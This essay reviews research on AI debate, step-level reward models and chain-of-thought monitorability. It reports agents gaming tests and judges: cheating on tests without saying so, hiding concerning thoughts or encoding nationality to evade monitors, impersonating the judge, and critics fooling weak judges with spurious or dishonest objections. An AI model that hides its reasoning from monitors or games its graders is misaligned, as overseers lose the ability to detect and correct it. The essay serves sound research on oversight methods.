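Liu and colleagues reward the model's written reasoning, and a debate about each line of a chain of thought would do the same. The main objection is that the text can stop showing how the model decides. Developers read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes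 that intention down.

Suppose a coding agent writes, "The tests use only five inputs, so I could just return the expected outputs." The critic attacks this line, the judge gives it a low score, and training makes such lines rarer. The agent may then cheat less, or it may cheat just as often without saying so, in which case the developer would have lost the clearest warning.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company's earlier work had shown that a model can learn to produce misleading reasoning to satisfy the reward, and that OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading chains of thought (CoT) directly. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning (RL). According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders should not be able to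 see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A debate over the raw chain of thought would conflict with that recommendation, because its judge is an automated grader that has to read the reasoning.

OpenAI accidentally broke its own policy by exposing chains of thought to graders in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It discovered this with a new detection system. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

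Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with this assessment. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant. But an effect too small to detect in the scores could still change a model over a very large training run. For example, a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and loses reward only in those attempts, might learn to stop mentioning them without changing its monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that the training had made the models hide concerning thoughts of this kind at perhaps 3%.

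The lack of visible damage from the accidents at OpenAI is weak evidence that step-level debate would be harmless. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored only 1.5% of attempts, and it may have mostly ignored the reasoning. A step-level debate would focus entirely on the reasoning and reward a critic for finding flaws in it, which would put far more pressure on the text.

Myopic training removes part of the danger, because the agent cannot earn reward by using a disguised thought to set up a later step. *MONA* therefore warns against combining a monitor's score with full-length reinforcement learning unless the developer will accept encoded reasoning. But even a MONA agent can learn to leave out thoughts that the critic would attack.

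In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for using nationality in its summary. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality instead of mentioning it, which suggests that penalties don't fully explain the concealment. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. Removing the grader would therefore not have guaranteed a summary that mentioned nationality openly.

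### Debating only the step the agent presents

Another arrangement hides the chain of thought from the debaters and the judge. At each step, the agent first reasons in private about what to do, including how to win approval, and then shows them only the step itself. A separate monitor reads the private reasoning for signs that the agent intends to deceive the judge, but its findings never affect the reward. Myopic training still removes the incentive for hacks that span several steps, and the monitor may catch a hack within a single step.

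Training still affects the private reasoning, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever reasoning led to a presented step that the judge approves. An agent can therefore learn to think about fooling the judge if such thoughts produce approved steps, but it gets no reward for hiding them. If the monitor finds such a plan, the developers can stop the run and repair the judge. Subtracting reward instead would mean grading the private reasoning after all.

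They also have to decide whether the agent may read its old private reasoning in later steps. If it may, it can carry plans forward in text that the judge never sees. If the software deletes the private text after each step, the judge will have seen everything the agent carries forward, but the agent must work out again anything it left out of the presented step.

This arrangement removes direct supervision of how the agent thinks. A critic can no longer quote the sentence where the reasoning went wrong, and a presented step may clearly and correctly justify a choice the agent made for other reasons. Rewarding understandability then makes the presented steps readable without making them faithful to the agent's actual reasoning. The monitor may notice when the two differ, but for long private chains it will usually have to be a model too, with errors of its own.

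Hiding the reasoning from graders may not keep it honest either. Redwood Research points out that researchers have seen training on outputs affect the chain of thought, even when the reward ignored it. Training a new model on an older model's outputs can also pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Redwood thinks either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from chains of thought.

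The more private reasoning the agent is allowed, the less of its work the debate supervises. An agent with a hundred thousand private tokens could solve an entire mathematics problem there, including every dead end and repetition, and then present a tidy proof line by line. The debate would check the proof but influence the agent's search only through which proofs it rewards. If the limit were a few sentences, the agent would have to do most of its work in the presented steps, where the critic could examine it, and the monitor would have little private text in which to find a plan.

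## Experiments in which models argue over single steps

Whatever text the copies debate, their verdicts on single steps have to be right often enough to train on. In *Debate4MATH*, Zhang and Xiong (2025) had two copies of one model argue over each step in the official solutions to almost 15,000 problems from two standard collections, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). This produced 46,290 verdicts, which they used to train a model.

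### Two copies debate before a smaller judge

Both debaters were instances of the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which kept the judge from favouring one for its style. The judge, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, came from another developer and was smaller, because earlier work had found that strong debaters with a weaker judge did better than weak debaters with a stronger judge. In each of two rounds, the first debater argued that the step was correct or useful, and the second replied that it was wrong or useless. No speech could exceed 200 tokens. The judge then named a winner and stated its confidence as a percentage, and the winner's position became the step's label.

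One of the problems asks for every k for which x/(x + 1) + x/(x + 2) = kx has exactly two complex roots. The official solution clears the fractions and notes that x = 0 is always a root. The debated step then sets k = 0, finds one other root, x = −3/2, and concludes that k = 0 works. The step is correct, and the second debater argued instead that the case added nothing valuable. The judge sided with the first debater with 85% confidence.

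The example shows a weakness in the rules. Each debater can win by arguing about either correctness or usefulness, so a step that is correct but adds nothing fits both positions, as does a step that is wrong but leads towards the answer. In these hard cases, readers can't tell from the label whether the judge scored correctness or usefulness.

The debaters and the judge also saw the correct final answer. This makes the debate easier than it would be on an unsolved problem, where a developer would need debate most.

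Zhang and Xiong do not compare these labels with human ones, though they could have run the same debates on PRM800K, the collection of human-marked steps from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The omission is more serious because they used official solutions, which are nearly always correct. There were therefore few real errors to find, and a step that the judge rejected was probably either unnecessary or mislabelled. The paper does not give the number of rejected steps, which would have been a simple first check.

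### The reward model and the solver

Zhang and Xiong then used the labels to train a reward model, built from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which holds its own debate about each new step. If y is a step's label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and r is the reward model's score, training minimises

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

For a step labelled correct, this loss is 0.16 if the model scores it 0.85 and 1.90 if the model scores it 0.15. The reward model therefore learns to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones. The formula contains no reward for winning a debate, so the debaters never learned to beat each other, which the constant-sum rule would have trained them to do. The experiment also can't show whether they would have learned to avoid challenging each other.

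The solver also started as LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, so the solver, debaters and judge all came from one base model, much as in the proposal. The solver trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and received a score for each step. PPO normally lets later rewards reinforce earlier steps, and the paper describes no change to this, so the method was process reward, not MONA.

The researchers compared the debate reward model with three others on 500 problems from MATH. They first used each model only to check the untrained solver's answers, then used it to train the solver.

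| Source of the scores | Used only to check answers | Used for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 24.0% | – |
| Outcome reward model | 27.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| Debate reward model | 25.8% | 45.1% |

The debate model ranked first as a source of training reward but last as a checker, behind even the outcome reward model, although Zhang and Xiong claim in the text that it "consistently outperforms others". They do not explain why the rankings differ. One reason could be that training averages over many scored steps, while a checker has to get each solution right. It is still odd that the least helpful checker provided the best training reward, and a difference between the training runs could also have produced the result.

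The lead over Math-Shepherd is about 2.2 points, which is how much chance alone typically moves a score near 45% on 500 problems. The gap of almost ten points to the ordinary process reward model is less likely to be due to chance. But the researchers did not have the LLaMA judge label the same steps without a debate, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the arguments and how much from having a model label official solutions at all.

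They did vary the number of rounds, again using the reward model only as a checker.

| Rounds | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens on MATH | Accuracy on GSM8K | Tokens on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | – | 78.8% | – |
| 1 | 25.1% | 151 | 79.0% | 95 |
| 2 | 25.8% | 342 | 80.1% | 189 |
| 3 | 26.0% | 495 | 80.4% | 324 |

On MATH, the first round gave more than half of the total gain, similar to what Elasky and colleagues found for whole answers. On GSM8K, the second round gave about two thirds of the gain. The third round added 0.2 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on the other, and used 45% and 71% more tokens, respectively. Zhang and Xiong's choice of two rounds is reasonable on these figures, but most of the differences are too small to support a general rule about how long debates should be.

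### A copy that plants errors and a copy that finds them

Official solutions give a critic little practice at finding mistakes. In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic, a NeurIPS 2025 conference paper), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a second copy of the model to supply mistakes. Both copies start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then train separately. The "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step to include a subtle error. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, then writes a short analysis and declares the step correct or incorrect.

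In one example, the solution converts the binary number 1011001 to base 4 by grouping its digits in pairs, which gives 1121. The generator chooses a calculation error from a list of five error types and writes 11121 instead, and the critic spots the extra digit.

An altered step might still be right, or its error might be harmless. To check, the researchers had the model that wrote the solution finish it several times from both the original step and the altered one. The altered step enters the game only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original succeed and none from the altered step do. With eight attempts from each, at least six from the original must succeed.

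The winner of each game receives +1 and the loser −1. The generator wins if the critic accepts a step that passed the test. It also gets a negative reward for alterations that fail the test, so it can't gain from harmless changes. Without that penalty in training, 12.1% of the generator's alterations passed, compared with 25.4% with it.

The critic also sees genuine steps from correct solutions and loses a point whenever it calls one of them wrong. This penalty is meant to discourage the critic from attacking good solutions, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did. But the penalty requires knowing which steps are good. Chen and colleagues take them from solutions with correct answers, and those solutions can still contain errors.

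Before the games began, both copies learned their roles from examples based on the steps that people had marked in PRM800K. GPT-4 wrote up the planted errors and condensed the critiques for these examples. The copies then trained through self-play, without further human marking.

The researchers tested the critic on three datasets of reasoning steps labeled by people. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, so guessing would score about 50%.

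| Model | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained as a critic | 62.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| Critic before self-play | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| Critic after one round | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| Critic after two rounds | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |

These are real gains for a small model, and they came from a game between two copies. DeltaBench contains steps from long chains of thought, which a step-level debate would have to handle. Before self-play, the critic recognised 45.9% of the correct steps there and 64.0% of the errors. After two rounds, it recognised 68.2% of the correct steps but only 52.8% of the errors. Its average improved because it raised fewer false alarms, but it also missed more errors.

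Process reward models trained on short solutions did worse on the same chains. Math-Shepherd's model caught 98.8% of the errors but accepted only 7.7% of the correct steps, so it rejected nearly every step. A model trained on PRM800K accepted 90.1% of the correct steps but caught only 26.8% of the errors. A developer who moves a step scorer from short solutions to long reasoning can't assume that it will keep working, or even that it will make the same kind of mistake.

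The game also needed evenly matched players. After one round, the generator beat the new critic in only 13.2% of games. When Chen and colleagues used those games for the second round, the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%, perhaps because it overfitted. The score rose to 77.7% when they instead had the new generator play the old critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time. Kenton and colleagues' critic also won too easily until they limited its words. Both cases suggest that constant-sum rewards keep a contest informative only if someone also watches the win rates.

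A critic can also be useful after training. Chen and colleagues had their critic check each step as another model worked, and that model rewrote a rejected step up to five times. On the 500 MATH problems, this raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 78.0% to 83.0% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, from 87.7% to 92.3%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the reasoning model fell from 53.8% to 52.6%. Zhang and Xiong's models were weak by later standards. The reasoning model's unaided score on MATH was almost twice that of the solver they trained, and a method that helps a solver scoring 24% may do little for one scoring 88%.

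Unlike a debate, Self-Play Critic has no proposer to defend the step and no judge to persuade. The completion test decides whether the altered step counts as an error, and the critic's arguments can't change the result. The experiment therefore supports the idea that opposed copies can train each other to find errors, but it doesn't test whether a judge would believe them. The test also affects what the critic learns, because it discards errors from which the solver recovers and would count a true but misleading remark as an error if it made every attempt fail.

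### A judge that reasons alone

A judge might also do well without debaters. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to write out an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. The judge and the solver start from the same base model, so one copy is judging another.

The judge's training labels come from completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*. Sixteen attempts to finish the solution after each step give an estimate of the chance of success. The simplest rule labels a step good if any attempt succeeds. A stricter rule divides the chance after the step by the chance before it and compares the ratio with a threshold, such as 0.8. A step that lowers the chance from 60% to 20% passes the simple rule but fails the strict one, with a ratio of 0.33. A step that lowers it from 60% to 55% passes both. The judge gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0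 otherwise.

Xiong and colleagues tested the judge on ProcessBench by asking it to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with wrong answers and accuracy on those with right answers, so a judge that always accepts or always objects scores low. With 7 billion parameters and the ratio rule, the judge scored 60.5. The same model scored 47.9 when trained the same way but giving its verdict without a written analysis, and a conventional classifier scored 35.7. With 1.5 billion parameters, the analysis added only about two points, so its benefit seems to depend on how well the judge can reason.

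The labelling rule also mattered. The larger judge scored 53.8 with the simple rule, and the best result, 61.9, came from a rule that combines the chance of success with the change in that chance. These scores aren't comparable with the critic's 77.7%, because Chen and colleagues asked about one step at a time from a balanced sample, which is easier.

Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised the best score by 2.2 points. Xiong and colleagues suspect that voting helps little because each verdict has only two possible values. The gain may also be small because the judge makes the same mistake in most of its runs. More votes cannot correct such a mistake, but a critic's objection might.

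The 7B solver improved from 73.3% to 79.0% on the 500 MATH problems when the judge checked each step during problem solving and the solver could make up to five new attempts after a rejection. A lone judge thus produced the same kind of gain as a critic trained through self-play. Neither experiment, nor the one by Zhang and Xiong, compares a debate with a lone judge that may write as many tokens as the debaters and judge together, which is the comparison a developer choosing between them would need most.

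Debate may produce labels with less computation than completions require. Producing the completions for the 7B judge took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors. Its solver wrote 768 tokens per solution on average, so finishing a solution 16 times from the halfway point takes roughly 6,000 tokens, compared with the 342 that Zhang and Xiong report for two rounds of debate on MATH. This comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, and completions have the advantage of a known relation to the right answer.

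Xiong and colleagues also had to decide what counted as a step. Blank lines, the usual dividers, often separate an equation from the sentence that explains it. The researchers therefore trained the solver to mark its own divisions, so that each step served one purpose, such as setting up an equation or checking a result. The average number of steps fell from 9.9 to 6.8 with no loss of accuracy. For most open models that reason at length, dividing at blank lines would produce over 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. The researchers expected their method to help with these models but lacked the resources to try it.

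Dividing a solution into steps is not enough to protect a judge from reward hacking. When Kenton and colleagues numbered the steps, reward hacking did not fall, and their judge still gave a single verdict on the final answer. The gains in the other experiments came from training a model to judge each step.

### How often the scorers raise false alarms

Most of these results come from mathematics, the field developers train most step scorers on. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) studied engineering problems. They used 150 templates that compute every intermediate quantity along with the answer. To test automatic scorers, they had experts mark each step of 300 solutions from five language models, with three experts per solution.

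Three open process reward models scored the steps in those solutions. Given one incorrect and one correct step, the best model would score the incorrect one lower about 82.5% of the time. But in solutions with correct answers, three out of four of its flags were false. No threshold made even 80% of those flags correct on held-out solutions.

Both findings can be true because errors are rare in solutions that end correctly. Suppose 2% of the steps are wrong, and a scorer flags half of the wrong steps and 3% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 10 of the 20 wrong ones and about 29 of the 980 sound ones, so about three-quarters of its flags are false. If an agent lost reward for every flag, most penalties within its successful solutions would fall on sound steps.

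A proposer could help here by defending the sound step, provided the judge can follow the defence. A calculator would be enough to catch many errors. Of the 178 incorrect steps that experts found in solutions with correct answers, 175 were slips in calculation. Gull and colleagues wrote a program that recomputes the arithmetic shown in a solution. An expert reached a decision on 189 of the program's flags in solutions from newer models, and confirmed 171 of them. It makes sense to run such a program before any debate and give its results to the judge. But the program can check only calculations that it can parse. Even combined with a language model that checked the remaining steps, it found only 36% of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers.

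Although the language model could see a correct derivation while it checked, only 7 of its 15 flags inside correct answers were right. Other language models were too lenient instead. In an earlier design, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each accepted between 90% and 97% of the incorrect steps they judged, excluding steps in solutions by the weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B. They did not noticeably favour models from their own family, since removing the judge related to the solver changed the score no more than removing another judge did.

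Errors of principle were even harder to catch. The marked solutions with correct answers contained almost none, so the researchers planted 60, each misstating a rule, criterion or formula without changing a number. For example, a solution about fluid flow might reverse the condition for turbulence and then use the right formula anyway. The arithmetic program caught none of the planted errors, and the four language models in this test each caught at most about a third. An outcome reward would miss them all, because the answers are correct. A critic could quote the misstated rule next to the correct one, leaving the judge a much narrower question, but Gull and colleagues did not test judges with a critic's help.

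## Why copies of the agent are used as debaters, and whether one should judge

A critic can point out a misstated rule only if it knows the rule. A copy of the agent knows whatever the agent learned in training, which is one reason to have copies debate. In the first debate proposal, as Quanta Magazine describes it, two similar copies of a strong model would argue in front of a judge. Irving compared this to self-play, which has helped AI systems improve at games.

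### What the copies share

"Copy" can refer to several arrangements, and an argument for one may not hold for another.

| Arrangement | Example | What the debaters share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights that trains in both roles | Alice and Bob in Kenton and colleagues' experiment | All parameters, throughout training | Prompts and private reasoning |
| Two sets of weights that start from one base model | The generator and the critic in Self-Play Critic | Their starting point | Prompts, parameters and skills |
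| One finished model that runs twice | The two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 in Carro and colleagues' debates | All parameters, which no longer change | Prompts and assigned positions |

Sharing weights matters most during training. When one model plays both roles, whatever it learns as the critic also changes the solver. Models trained separately can diverge, and one can become too strong for the other, as happened in Self-Play Critic after a single round.

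The developer decides separately what each copy gets to read. Two copies with identical weights have different information if one has worked through a problem and the other is given only the resulting step. The developer can widen this gap by hiding the agent's private reasoning from the critic, or narrow it by showing the critic everything.

### The case for copies, and what weakens it

Copies of the agent are used as debaters because they have equal ability. With unequal debaters, the accuracy of the verdict can depend on which one defends the correct answer. Suppose the stronger debater wins 90% of debates when it defends the correct answer and 50% when it defends the wrong one. The verdict is then right 90% of the time when the stronger debater has the correct side, and 50% when the weaker one does.

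Using identical copies as debaters keeps differences in skill from affecting the result. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a judge's accuracy as how often it picks the correct answer in debates between two identical copies of a debater. If the side with the correct answer wins a share p of the debates, each copy wins p of its debates on that side and 1 − p on the other. Each copy therefore wins half the time when averaged over both sides, so p measures only how much easier it is to defend the correct answer in front of this judge.

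Debaters with equal ability can still have unequal positions. In a debate about a single step, one copy must defend the step and the other must attack it, so swapping sides can't cancel out an advantage of either role. In their post about the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues write that Bob had a clear advantage because it could read Alice's solution first and adapt its critique. Alice had to write a solution that would withstand any critique Bob made.

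Lies may be easier to expose than to defend, but only if the opponent knows as much as the liar. A copy of the agent has the same knowledge, so if the agent knows the exceptions to a theorem, the copy does too. A model can also find errors in answers that it could not have improved on. Elasky and colleagues' debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own, but as verifiers they classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. A critic that approved every answer would be right about as often as the solver, so the difference reflects an ability to spot errors.

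A critic that is a copy of the agent doesn't automatically know what the agent found out while working. After 50,000 tokens of private search, an agent may have discovered that a formula fails for negative numbers. A critic that sees only the presented step would have to rediscover this. Both copies may also make the same mistake if it comes from their shared weights.

A critic may also detect an error and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic, Bob, separately on solutions from a frozen Alice, using the true answers to set the reward. When they rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly, it learned fairly well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's feedback was too noisy or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict.

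Using copies as debaters could also let oversight improve along with the agent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael write that this requires models to get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. If they do, debates between more capable models should lead to more accurate verdicts. Self-play training improved judge accuracy in their experiments, which used questions about short stories. In such tests, as Julian Michael explains in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read the story and can show the judge verified quotations, but the judge has not read it. A better debater can then help simply by finding better evidence, which is less useful when the judge can already see everything.

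It is uncertain whether refutation keeps up as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite an earlier finding that larger models become better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice and Bob both stopped improving before training ended. The win rate between their current versions is the same whether both improve equally or neither improves, so the researchers had each player compete against earlier and later versions of the other. Bob improved during roughly the first 25% of training and Alice during the first 40%. After that, neither made consistent progress, although the researchers saw no clear sign of the players cycling through strategies.

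A more practical reason to use copies is that one set of weights takes half the memory of two and can learn both roles at once. For each problem, Kenton and colleagues picked one turn of the debate at random. The model played the debate once up to that turn, wrote several alternatives for it, and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. The researchers updated the weights using only the alternatives at the chosen turn, so training compared critiques with other critiques of the same solution, and solutions with other solutions to the same problem.

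Using one model for both roles has a drawback if the roles interfere with each other. Training rewards the critic for sounding certain that something is wrong, whereas a solver should sound certain only when it is right. Different prompts help the model keep these habits separate but don't guarantee it. Practice at finding errors could, however, make the solver more careful. Kenton and colleagues list interference as a possible drawback but did not measure it.

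Finally, the judge can't favour one model's style over another's if both debaters are the same model. Language models that act as judges are known to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own output. Zhang and Xiong used two instances of one model partly for this reason.

Using copies stops the judge from favouring one model over another, but the judge can still favour one style of writing, and training can give the two roles different styles. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Bob learned to use bold type and capital letters, and Alice did the same in her rebuttals. The judge also preferred long texts, which helped Bob even though Alice had exactly the same weights.

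### One model against itself, before a weaker judge

The DeepMind experiment is the most direct test of several of these arguments, because one model trained in both roles while the judge stayed fixed. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debating model started slightly below this but quickly passed it.

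Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it approves, and TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects.

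Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge approves 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so its MCC is 0.63. After the solver learns to persuade it, the judge approves 68 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. It now approves 95% of solutions, up from 75%, which looks like progress to a developer without an answer key. But its MCC has fallen to 0.15, because it now approves almost all the wrong solutions too.

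This is roughly what happened when Alice trained without a critic. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial. Alice impersonated the judge or Bob in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. With Bob in the debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Alice's peak accuracy was 72.6% with an unaided judge, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with an answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and the answer key. These figures combine four runs with a critic and three without, but only one run with the answer key. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had a higher peak than the unaided judge, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

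These results show that a copy can help keep a judge reliable under training pressure, but all of the debates were about whole solutions, so they don't show that a copy can do the same for single steps. A judge of steps would give many more verdicts per problem, including some on whether a step is useful, and even mathematics has no answer key for that.

Critiques needed a word limit because Alice lost nearly every debate without one. Her reward was then close to zero whether her solution was right or wrong, so training did little to favour right solutions. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a limit, accuracy collapsed. Even with a 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

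According to the same post, the researchers tolerated this behaviour because they keep only Alice's first response after training, so Bob's critiques matter only for their effect on Alice. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, and accept that Bob may lie as long as Alice's solutions are correct and aligned.

This reasoning is more convincing when the roles have separate weights. If Alice and Bob share weights, the developer can discard Bob's critiques but not what the model learned by writing them. The finished agent would keep the ability to write skilled and sometimes dishonest critiques, and a different prompt might bring it out. This risk follows from the design, though the experiment did not measure how often it happens.

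### When the critic learns to fool the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent project that had a less reassuring result. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. The model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. During training, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

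The solver can improve even with a judge this harsh, as long as better solutions still get more votes. Suppose correct solutions get 20% of the votes and wrong ones get 5%. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but the solver still gets four times as much reward for a correct one. However, the commenter's scheme also trains an approval model on the judge's verdicts, and that model would learn to give low scores to good steps.

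Kenton and colleagues point to the choice of problems as an important difference between the two studies. The model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of the problems it was given, so it had little left to learn. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, much stricter limits on critiques and a more capable judge. Because the studies differ in so many ways, we can't tell which difference kept Kenton and colleagues' judge reliable. Wells and colleagues also used only one training run for each format in their main comparison.

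### Whether the critic has to improve at all

If a copy is valuable because it improves with the agent, a critic that keeps learning should help more than one that doesn't. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this without training a model. They used best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge then scored every combination. The researchers could use this pool to calculate what stronger selection would do without writing new texts. If an answer ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that best-of-n selects it is

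(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers and n = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% in a random draw. The researchers applied the same rule to the critic but selected the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most. This meant they could improve the solver and the critic independently.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Adding a single ordinary critique reversed this. Selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference there or on the other two sets of problems, ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (formal mathematics). Debate helped more than giving the solver extra thinking tokens on programming and the puzzles, but less on formal mathematics.

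These results support having a critic but give no reason to train it, though the evidence against training it is weak. The main tests used only 28 problems, the debaters could not reason privately, and the judge gave its score in a single token. Selection also becomes noisier as it gets stricter, which could hide a small benefit. The researchers say their results don't settle whether a stronger critic helps.

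Best-of-n selection also can't reproduce an important effect of training, which is that a solver can discover a trick on one problem and then use it on thousands of others. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A critic that doesn't learn may be good enough for choosing among 50 solutions but fail against a solver that has trained against it for months. In preliminary DeepMind runs, using a frozen critic worked no better than using none.

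### Whether the judge should be a copy too

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal extended the tests to mathematics. They found that the critic must classify answers better than the judge for debate to help, which is a problem if the judge is a copy of the critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it handles correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table compares a judge that reads only the proposed answer with the same judge after a full debate.

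| Debaters | Judge | Task | Answer only | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 71.9 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 66.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 64.1 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 75.0 | 74.6 |
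| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the gpt-oss mathematics result, a judge that read the step alone did just as well as debate, and a developer who scores steps has that option. Elasky and colleagues count the result as a success because debate beat a format in which the solver keeps defending its answer unopposed. Under the stricter comparison with a judge alone, debate clearly helped in four of the eight cases.

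The difference in ability between critic and judge explains much of the pattern. In the two programming cases without a clear gain, the critic classified answers less than one point better than the judge, if at all. These judges also checked answers less when a critic took part. In the reviewed debates where gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict, it had verified the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

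Where debate helped in the original experiments, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect acquired the critic's ability to classify answers. Elasky and colleagues report high rates of checking for these judges, but the later post suggests that the judges may largely have accepted the critic's verdicts without checking them. With Qwen3.5-122B as the critic, the judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the problems the critic got wrong were harder.

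No judge in these tests was identical to the debaters, so the effect of using one can only be inferred. The findings suggest that a judge with the same weights, information and time to think as the critic should classify steps about as well, and so would gain little from the critic's opinion. Two runs of one model do make some different mistakes by chance, but averaging several of the judge's own verdicts would correct many of those without the critic.

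Wells and colleagues came close to testing this when they used the debaters' own model as the judge. The solver's accuracy then rose by similar amounts with and without a critic. This fits the inference but doesn't prove it, because the judge could already classify almost every solution correctly when training began. Harsh critiques misled this judge too, though more slowly and less severely than they misled the smaller one.

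A judge identical to the critic could benefit more from the critic's work if it had less time than the critic. The critic might spend 10,000 tokens searching for a flaw and then describe it in 100 words, which the judge could check in 500 tokens. The judge would get most of the benefit of the search without repeating it. For example, finding a division by zero in a long derivation can take much more work than confirming it once someone has pointed to the line.

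Giving the judge less information than the debaters could have the same effect. In their survey of earlier work, Carro and colleagues report that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but did not consistently beat an unaided judge when the debaters and judge had the same material. A very long chain of thought naturally creates this difference in information. The debaters could read all 300,000 tokens, while the judge read only the current step and the passages they quoted. The judge would be cheaper to run but would depend on the debaters to quote what matters.

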